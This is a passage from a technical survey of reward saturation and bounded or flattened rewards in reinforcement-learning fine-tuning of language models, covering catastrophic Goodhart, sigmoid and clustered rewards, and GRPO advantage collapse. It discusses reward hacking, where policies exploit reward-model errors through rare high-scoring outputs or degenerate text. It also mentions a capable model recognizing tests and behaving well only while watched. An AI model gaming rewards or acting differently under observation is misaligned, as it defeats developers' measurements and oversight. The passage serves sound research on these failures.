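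A reward that depends on the sample can also turn drift into a steady push. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses training that rewards an answer for matching the majority of the sampled answers. With three samples and no baseline, the average push towards A is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A, so it favours whichever answer is already more common. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves two thirds of that push. As the policy approaches certainty, the samples all agree and every answer receives the full reward, whether or not it is correct.

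### Random rewards as a test of drift

Experiments with random rewards show how far a policy can move when its reward contains no information about quality. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found large gains for Alibaba's Qwen models but often none for other model families. In their best-known result, summarized in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

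A random reward isn't saturated, because it differs between answers, but its average advantage is zero for every answer. One explanation for the gains from training on random rewards is PPO-style clipping, which GRPO also uses and which may favour behaviour already common in the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but is too weak to supply a useful learning signal. Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation, and the question is still open.

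Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the clearest evidence that the starting model matters. They trained two checkpoints of one model, from slightly different stages of development, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. Individual runs varied widely, as expected from drift, but both averages were positive, so a random walk with no preferred direction in accuracy can't fully explain the gains. A constant reward with a matching baseline would have changed neither checkpoint.

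### What windup requires

Windup requires an error that persists at a limit. A saturated reward can produce one if another part of the training system has a target beyond the sensor's range. Suppose a program raises the weight on a reward until the average score reaches 1.2, but the scale stops at 1. The error never falls below 0.2, however well the policy performs, so the program raises the weight forever. This is ordinary integrator windup, caused by the unreachable target.

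Adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, offers a closer parallel to drift. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), parameters can drift under disturbances when the signals in the loop don't vary enough to identify the right values. The system may then "burst", behaving badly all of a sudden after a quiet period. In an example from *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller's internal parameters grew without bound under a persistent disturbance while it continued to regulate the output very well. This growth didn't require a saturated actuator, and anyone watching only the output would have missed it.

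Engineers counter parameter drift with a leak, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, or a dead zone, which skips updates when errors are small. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA and Boeing used both in the neural network of an experimental F-15 flight controller. A saturated reward with a baseline equal to it works rather like a dead zone, because differences between answers at the ceiling produce no update.

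### Alignment as feedback control

The broadest use of control theory in this area concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (Beren Millidge, 2025) considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Millidge compares hoping to get a system's values exactly right at the start to launching a rocket at Mars with no means of steering, so that small errors would grow until it missed. Real missions succeed because they measure and correct deviations on the way, often with controllers much simpler than the system they steer.

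The proposal has demanding requirements. Developers would need sensors, such as behavioural tests and methods for reading a model's internals, that cover most of the ways its values could shift. They would also need to define the target and the distance from it, and to have actuators, such as further training, that reliably push in a known direction. In Millidge's example, turning up a dial labelled "go left" can have an irregular effect, but it must not send the system right. Corrections also have to arrive in time, so Millidge suggests pausing the system after each round of self-improvement.

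Control engineers can sometimes manage without knowing which way to push a system. Emami and colleagues mention Nussbaum functions, gains that swing between positive and negative values so that the controller tries both directions. But this means deliberately pushing the system the wrong way for a while, which is hard to accept when the system is a powerful AI. On a plateau, the right direction can't be found because adjusting the input either way leaves the reading unchanged.

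A reader's comment on Millidge's post makes the most serious objection, which is that nobody has a precise setpoint for good values or a reliable measure of a model's distance from it. The reader argues that with such a measure, developers could train the weights towards the target and wouldn't need control theory. This goes a little too far, since a good measure doesn't remove delays or disturbances, but feedback can't make up for a bad sensor.

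A feedback method can work without a setpoint. Extremum seeking, one of the methods that Hauswirth and colleagues review, adds a small oscillation to the input, multiplies the measured cost by the same oscillation, and follows the average of the product, which approximates the slope. If the cost doesn't change with the input, the product averages to zero and the method has no slope to follow. Tests of a model's values therefore need enough range as well as broad coverage.

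Another reader points out that control theory usually assumes continuous change, but self-improvement proceeds in finite steps, and small modifications could have large effects. Pausing between steps limits the delay but doesn't limit how much a single step can change the system.

Measuring a model also differs from measuring a room's temperature, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Millidge's plan is to start with a model that is already well aligned, hoping it will help the controller or at least not work against it. The loop then depends on some of the alignment it is supposed to maintain.

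## Rewards bounded or flattened on purpose

Some developers deliberately create plateaus in the reward, by capping it or by giving groups of answers the same score, even though an optimizer learns nothing from a reward that doesn't change. They argue that reward models are least reliable at very high scores, which are the scores that optimization pushes toward. Above a cap, a policy gains nothing by exploiting the reward model's errors.

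### Rare answers with enormous scores

The usual protection against a reward model's errors is the KL penalty on drift from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than t shrinks as t grows. The tail is light if this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a bell curve, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

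When the tail is heavy, a policy can raise its average reward as far as it likes at almost no KL cost. It only has to produce answers with errors above some high threshold t with probability c/t, and otherwise behave as before. Each of these answers is worth at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly:

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(X > t))

As t grows, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero. Under an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the cost approaches a constant. The table shows this for c = 1, with one tail of each kind. In every case, the average error rises by roughly 1 to 1.5.

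| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL cost if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if P(X > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.9 percent of the time. Its answers are therefore about as good as before on average, but its reward has risen substantially. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The proof also applies to language models because they build a text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any reweighting of complete answers, there is therefore a policy that produces it.

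This trick doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed, because a limited KL divergence then allows only a limited gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

A bounded reward has no tail beyond its limits, so rare behaviour can add only a little to the average. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, changing the policy's behaviour on 0.1 percent of occasions can raise the average by at most 0.001. More generally, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that raising the average of such a reward by 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 from the original policy, however the behaviour changes.

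The bound has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues consider a training objective that instead takes the sigmoid of the average reward and subtracts the KL penalty. A few enormous scores can then push the average so high that the sigmoid saturates. After that, the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL penalty, which returns the policy to its starting behaviour apart from the rare exploits.

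### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of a few hundredths of a point.

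Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimization that researchers already observe. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because a reward model's errors depend on an answer's true quality, which can cause over-optimization even when the errors have light tails. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but scores mediocre ones with a lot of random error. Its scores are right on average and its errors have light tails, yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

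A bound can also introduce an error. Profits in stock trading are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one once both exceed the bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about tails and separates two outcomes. Further optimization of the measure is useless for the real goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, selecting for higher scores continues to improve the goal.

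In their heavy-tailed example, large errors are linked to low true values, and the expected value of answers scoring above m falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling m cuts the expected value to a quarter if b = 3 and to a sixteenth if b = 5. A lighter tail can therefore do more damage, as long as the optimizer still gains from higher scores.

### Changing the penalty instead

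Another response leaves the reward unbounded and replaces the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1:

D = (1/(α − 1)) × log E[(π/π₀)^(α−1)]

Here π/π₀ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and E is the average over the policy's answers. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so even a huge ratio adds little if the answer is rare. The Rényi divergence raises the ratio to a power before averaging, so huge ratios dominate the average. In the last row of the table above, the heavy-tailed policy makes its exploits a million times more likely. Its KL is 0.013, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9.

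Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward, provided the tail shrinks like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not the power law in the table. To test the idea, they trained a small language model on reward scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking but creates heavy tails. They used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty as the policy moved away from its starting point, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

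They found the same pattern without altering the scores, by training a policy to find token sequences that a reward model overrates. The scores of the policy's outputs had a heavy tail, so scores that are light-tailed on ordinary text can still be heavy-tailed on adversarial text. The setup was artificial, however, because the reward model received only the response tokens, not the prompt.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for a related penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to order 2. It limits how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the policy's answers stop resembling the reward model's training data. Such alternatives have had little lasting use so far. Lambert observes that new regularization methods often appear in the literature and then disappear in the next version of the same model line. Bounding the reward is easier to adopt because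 it changes one formula and leaves the KL penalty in place.

### The sigmoid reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such formulas. They propose that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then saturate gradually. Their own version, Preference as Reward, is:

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer, r_ref is its score for an answer by the starting model to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid. Training begins near r = r_ref, where the reward is 0.5 and the curve is steepest. Moving from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, while moving from 5 to 6 points above raises it by only 0.004.

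Developers fit the same formula to human choices when they train the reward model, so the shaped reward is the model's estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. A reward of 0.88 means 88 times out of 100, and the maximum of 1 means always.

Fu and colleagues average the result over ten reference answers by default, but using one worked about as well. Using σ(r) without a reference worked much worse. Raw scores have no meaningful zero, so without a reference, training may begin on a flat part of the sigmoid.

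They also prove a limit on the variance of the return G, the discounted sum of rewards over an answer's tokens. If the reward at each token lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, then G lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), which gives:

Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

A lower variance makes the return easier for PPO's critic to predict, but with the γ of 0.999 that Fu and colleagues used, the bound on the variance is a million. A tighter bound is possible because the sigmoid reward arrives only at the last token. Its contribution to the return lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of that contribution is at most 0.25. Either way, the argument applies to any reward with the same range, so it can't be used to show that the sigmoid is the best choice.

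### Bounded rewards that worked and failed

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of preference comparisons. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions. The win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

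| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward training | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score r | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref), with a high reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max, rescaled to 0–1 by the running extremes | 67.0% | 4.88 |
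| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

In the unshaped run, the reward kept rising while the answers became nearly worthless, a severe form of over-optimization that Fu and colleagues call reward hacking. In one of their examples, a policy answered a request for slides on chip design with an incoherent string of technical and aerospace terms.

Clipping bounds the reward at any moment, yet it did no better than the unshaped score. Judging from the formulas, this may be because the clipping band follows the running mean, though Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, every answer above 3 receives 3. Once the policy has learned an exploit that raises the mean to 10, the band runs from 9 to 11, and better exploits receive higher rewards again. The reward therefore has no fixed ceiling, and the critic has to predict ever larger numbers.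 Standardizing keeps the numbers small, but an answer one standard deviation above the current average always receives 1, so the policy always has an incentive to raise its score.

The sigmoid reward compares each answer with reference answers from a frozen model, so an answer 5 points above the reference earns 0.993 throughout training. With min-max scaling, if the running minimum and maximum cover the whole run, each new record widens the range and shrinks the reward for a given improvement, but the score needed for the maximum reward can keep rising. Consistent with this, the min-max policy's win rate fell when Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, while the sigmoid policy's stayed high.

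The log-sigmoid is bounded above by 0 but has no lower bound. When a score r is far below the reference r_ref, the log-sigmoid is almost equal to r − r_ref, so very bad answers can still produce large negative rewards. The reference is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so most early answers fall on the steep side of the curve.

In another of their experiments, replacing r with min(r, c) for a constant c such as 5 reduced over-optimization, and lower values of c reduced it more. This supports the importance of a fixed limit, but min(r, c) also has no floor, so the experiment isn't a clean test against the moving band.

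### Where the curve flattens

Even a fixed bound can fail if the reward saturates too late. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(−3(x−3))), where x is the score relative to the reference. This function is almost flat at x = 0, rises steeply around x = 3 and then saturates. The policy improved slowly at first and over-optimized the reward later in the run.

A likely reason is that the shifted curve gives nearly all its reward for gains in the range where the reward model can't be trusted. In their check of the reward model's predictions, its estimated preference for the policy's answers agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, but was unreliable above that. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to x = 1.4, where the ordinary sigmoid has already covered 60 percent of its rise from 0.5 to 1, while the shifted curve has covered less than 1 percent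 of its own. A ceiling helps most if it begins to take effect where the measurement becomes unreliable, although it also hides any real improvement above that level.

### Other algorithms, and when to stop

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between sigmoid and unshaped rewards on a second preference dataset with four base models, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. When PPO was trained on the unshaped reward, win rates eventually fell for three of the four models. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model's win rate fell to zero, a collapse that the sigmoid prevented. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, was stable under both rewards. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 200 answer pairs. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0 percent of cases and the other in 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5-nano, but each researcher's choices matched GPT-5-nano's on only about three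 quarters of individual pairs.

The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent under the unshaped reward. Under the sigmoid reward, the win rate also fell while the reward rose, but it ended near 62 percent. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward led to a slightly higher win rate than the sigmoid, 84 percent against 81. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilizing the critic. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also undo part of the flattening.

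Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 74 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. For this kind of data, avoiding the learned reward can work better than bounding it.

Developers can use the plateau as a signal to stop training. In these experiments the sigmoid reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, and developers can watch the reward curve without running a judge. The sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, but mainly kept later checkpoints nearly as good, so the exact stopping time mattered less. However, the plateau shows only that the reward model predicts that the policy will beat the reference almost every time. In the Llama run with GRPO, the predicted win rate rose while the real one fell, so developers still need an occasional outside check.

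### Different scores for equally good answers

A ceiling flattens the top of the reward scale, but a reward model can give different scores to equally good answers anywhere on the scale. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem, which they call oversensitivity, in *Discretizing Reward Models*.

One of their prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Several players won singles or doubles titles that year, so several names are equally correct. Skywork V1, a leading open reward model, gave them very different scores. The table lists four of the answers as a group, and each advantage is an answer's score minus the group's mean. The last column shows what the advantages would be if every correct answer scored 1 and every wrong one 0.

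| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | +8.0 | +0.25 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | +7.6 | +0.25 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −6.1 | +0.25 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −9.5 | −0.75 |

Training on the raw scores lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Cabal", almost as strongly as that of the wrong answer, "Sock". Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the error is a fixed function of the answer. The same irrelevant features raise the score every time, so the policy can learn to produce them.

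Flattening helps here because the score differences among correct answers contain no information about quality. Giving those answers the same reward removes the steady push towards the ones the reward model happens to score higher. The policy can still drift towards one correct answer by chance, as in the Pólya urn. If some of the answers were better than others, flattening would discard useful information.

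The sigmoid reward wouldn't solve this problem. With Strýcová's answer as the reference, Djokovic's would get a reward of 0.60 and Cabal's about one millionth, practically the same as Sock's.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two abilities separately, ignoring score differences smaller than a tolerance ε. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 percent and a specificity of 25 percent on the full set of Wimbledon answers. Standard benchmarks for reward models mostly test the first ability, since their designers usually assume that one answer is better than the rest.

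### Why raw scores can't do both

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the two groups' average scores are 1 unit apart. Each score also contains an error spread evenly between −½ and +½, so every good answer still outscores every bad one. Viswanathan and colleagues derive:

Discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

Specificity = ε(2 − ε)

With zero tolerance (ε = 0), discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. A larger tolerance raises specificity but treats some good and bad answers as equal. On the raw scores, the average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. Replacing the raw scores with a reward of 1 above a threshold halfway between the groups and 0 below it makes both measures perfect.

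This model favours thresholds because the two groups never overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse errors that follow a bell curve, where some bad answers outscore good ones. They prove that the halfway threshold still gives a higher average of the two measures than raw scores do at any tolerance below 1 unit. However, thresholding now loses some of the ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the groups are two standard deviations apart, a raw score ranks a good answer above a bad one 92 percent of the time. After thresholding, the good answer receives the higher reward only 71 percent of the time, and most of the remaining pairs are ties.

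### Grouping scores without knowing the answers

In practice nobody knows where the thresholds belong, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by checking how stable each score is. They run the reward model four times on every answer, each time switching off a random 2 percent of its internal signals (dropout). The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the answer's score is. The algorithm uses the scores and their spreads to estimate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. It then groups the answers into clusters in which every pair's probability exceeds a minimum, and rewards each answer with the rank of its cluster. This lengthens GRPO training by about 15 percent.

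The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it does require choosing Δ, which the researchers did separately for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. They chose 10 points for Skywork V1. With little variation between the dropout runs, this setting would put Djokovic and Strýcová in one cluster and Cabal and Sock in another. Clustering by score can remove small false differences, but it can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one with a similar score.

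On the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that includes prompts with several correct answers, clustering improved the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four reward models tested. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42 to 53 percent, while discriminative ability fell from 99 to 97 percent. For GRM, specificity rose from 41 to 79 percent, but discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 percent. The benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, fell sharply for all four models.

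### Results from training

In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether flattening rewards stops a policy from learning a spurious preference. They trained reward models on pairs of answers in which 80 or 90 percent of the preferences favored following instructions and the rest favored hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20 percent hedging pairs, one of these policies' answers to a riddle turned into a string of qualifications, while the policy trained on scores flattened by clustering settled on a short answer. Across the runs, clustering reduced hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

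Clipping the extreme scores worked well when 10 percent of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly at 20 percent. Clipping limits the size of a score without separating its useful and spurious components, and the researchers suggest that at 20 percent it removes more of the useful reward than of the spurious one.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 ordinary prompts, using four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards across three benchmarks. By their count, clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and did not differ significantly in the other 14. The table shows the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 47.2 on MATH before training.

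| Reward model | Raw, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw, strong penalty | Clustered, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most with ArmoRM. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores had made the policy much worse than it was before training, and clustering mostly repaired that damage but didn't raise the policy above its starting level. With the better Skywork models, clustering made little difference or did harm. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 is statistically insignificant only because one of the three runs failed, which made the spread between runs very large. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Three runs per setting are too few to rule out that clustering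 sometimes makes such failures more likely.

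## How learning behaves when scores reach the maximum

Rewards also go flat when nobody intended it, because the policy gets good at the task. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer gives 1 every time once the policy stops making mistakes. The effect on training is easiest to see in GRPO. For a group of answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

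The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### Three groups near the ceiling

If 15 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each right answer gets +0.26. If half the answers were right, every advantage would be +1 or −1. A wrong answer therefore gets almost four times as much weight when it is the only one of the 16 as when half are wrong.

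Penalizing a rare failure is useful if the failure is real, but the checker may be wrong. If a policy is wrong 1 percent of the time and the checker also rejects 1 percent of correct answers, perhaps because it can't parse an unusual format, then about half of the apparent failures are correct answers, and training penalizes them as strongly as real errors.

When all 16 answers are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

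Suppose a reward model gives two answers 0.991 and 0.989. As in the earlier example with a small reward for brevity, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here 0.001, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a full success and a full failure. Without the division, the advantages would be only +0.001 and −0.001. The sigmoid reward described earlier produces these scores for answers 4.7 and 4.5 points above the reference, shrinking a gap of 0.2 points to 0.002. If the reward model's raw scores vary by 0.2 points for reasons unrelated to quality, the policy is learning from noise.

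The signal in GRPO doesn't fade smoothly as scores approach the maximum. With continuous scores, the signal can stay at full strength until the last difference between scores in a group disappears. With a right-or-wrong checker, the signal becomes rarer because fewer groups contain any difference.

### How often a group is uniform

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the name "advantage collapse" to the case where all rewards in a group are equal, and warns that ordinary loss and accuracy curves look stable while it happens. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the g answers in a group are independent, the chance that all of them are right or all are wrong is:

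p^g + (1 − p)^g

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) also derives the expected variance of the rewards in a group, p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. The table shows both quantities.

| Chance of solving the prompt | Uniform groups, g = 8 | Uniform groups, g = 16 | Expected variance, g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 0.219 |
| 80% | 17% | 3% | 0.140 |
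| 95% | 66% | 44% | 0.042 |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.009 |

Larger groups postpone the problem, but doubling the number of answers per group does so only until the error rate has halved. The success rate at which half of all groups contain only answers with the same score is 91.7 percent with 8 answers per group and 95.8 percent with 16.

Average accuracy can hide uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same score. A policy that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50 percent, but all of its groups are uniform. Real training sets are less extreme. In a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero variance in 58.77 percent of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.8 percent late, and the uniform groups used more than 46 million tokens. These figures include groups in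 which every answer was wrong.

In two other studies, groups with little or no variation in reward were concentrated near the top of the scale. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that low-variance groups became dominant during the training of agents that operate phone apps, and that they were most concentrated near a mean reward of 1. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended prompts, using a small judge model to score each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5 percent had no variation and so provided no learning signal. In 95.5 percent of those uniform groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, and in only 2.2 percent did every answer score 0.2 or less.

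### Variance and the size of the gradient

Uniform groups are the extreme case of a more general result. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt x:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

V(x) is the policy's expected reward on the prompt x, and the left side is the length of its gradient. L is the number of tokens in an answer, γ limits how strongly the model's logits react to a change in its weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient's length falls by a factor of 100.

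The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even when the average is far below the maximum. Suppose a policy almost always gives answers worth 0.5 but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving one worth 1. The standard deviation of its reward is 0.0005. A large improvement is possible, but the gradient toward it is tiny because the better answer is so rare.

PPO has the same problem, and Adam, the optimizer most developers use, doesn't solve it. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose scores vary little still contributes little compared with the other prompts.

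For individual prompts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes updates shrink more slowly as scores approach the maximum. In a policy with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, the plain gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer, while GRPO's average update in a large group is proportional to the square root of that. Going from 50 to 99 percent accuracy shrinks the plain gradient about 25 times and GRPO's update about 5 times. If scores are continuous and the differences between them all shrink by the same factor, GRPO's update doesn't shrink at all. Near the maximum, the division enlarges the small differences that remain between scores, which lets learning continue but also amplifies noise.

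In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the bound on the gradient to derive a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result also holds for the true reward, which the reward model approximates.

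A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be poor for training, because accuracy measures the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same interplay between accuracy and variance in the scores. They also prove that the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. A reward model that worked well early in a run may therefore stop being useful once the policy's answers all score near the maximum.

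### What steers the policy when the main reward is flat

When every answer in a group earns the same main reward, the update for that prompt comes only from the other terms in the objective. Depending on the run, these may be a KL penalty, an entropy bonus, a length penalty or another secondary reward. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these terms more thoroughly than others.

*EP-GRPO* reports that only the KL penalty still guided the policy in steps with zero variance. The frequency of such steps doesn't show how far the penalty moved the policy during them. In runs without the penalty, a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update.

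Aphale and Liu tested a KL penalty when scores were near the minimum rather than the maximum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO after different amounts of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The checkpoint with the most supervised training had the highest accuracy before GRPO but the worst results during it. By step 200, only 2 percent of its attempts succeeded. At that rate, all the attempts would get the same score in 85 percent of groups of 8. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 lowered that checkpoint's best pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, from 0.527 to 0.461. It also lowered a better-performing checkpoint's from 0.824 to 0.684. They ran this test with only one random seed and one penalty weight, so a different weight might have worked.

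Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. An entropy bonus rewards variety, so when the main reward is flat, it should push the policy towards more random answers until something else stops it. Most available measurements track entropy under GRPO without such a bonus. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, where it already solved 82.5 percent of problems, and found that entropy stayed at about 0.20 to 0.25 while answers levelled off at about 1,200 tokens.

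In Aphale and Liu's failing run, by contrast, entropy fell by 78 percent between steps 10 and 400. They describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which similar answers lead to uniform rewards, the gradient disappears, and the optimizer's momentum and weight decay degrade the policy further. The missing gradient can explain why the policy struggled to recover, but not the original fall in accuracy, which happened while more groups still provided a signal. The policy also recovered part of its pass@10 later in the run, so learning had not stopped completely.

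The effect of secondary rewards is the best documented. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Under GRPO, the average answer shrank from 2,212 to 834 tokens, while accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.8 to 33.2 percent. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 8.3 percent.

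That experiment shows how much damage an easy secondary reward can do. Whenever the answers in a group were all right or all wrong, only length could make their rewards differ, and GRPO scaled that difference up to full strength. Correctness was far from its maximum, so the result doesn't show what happens after a policy has mastered its main task.

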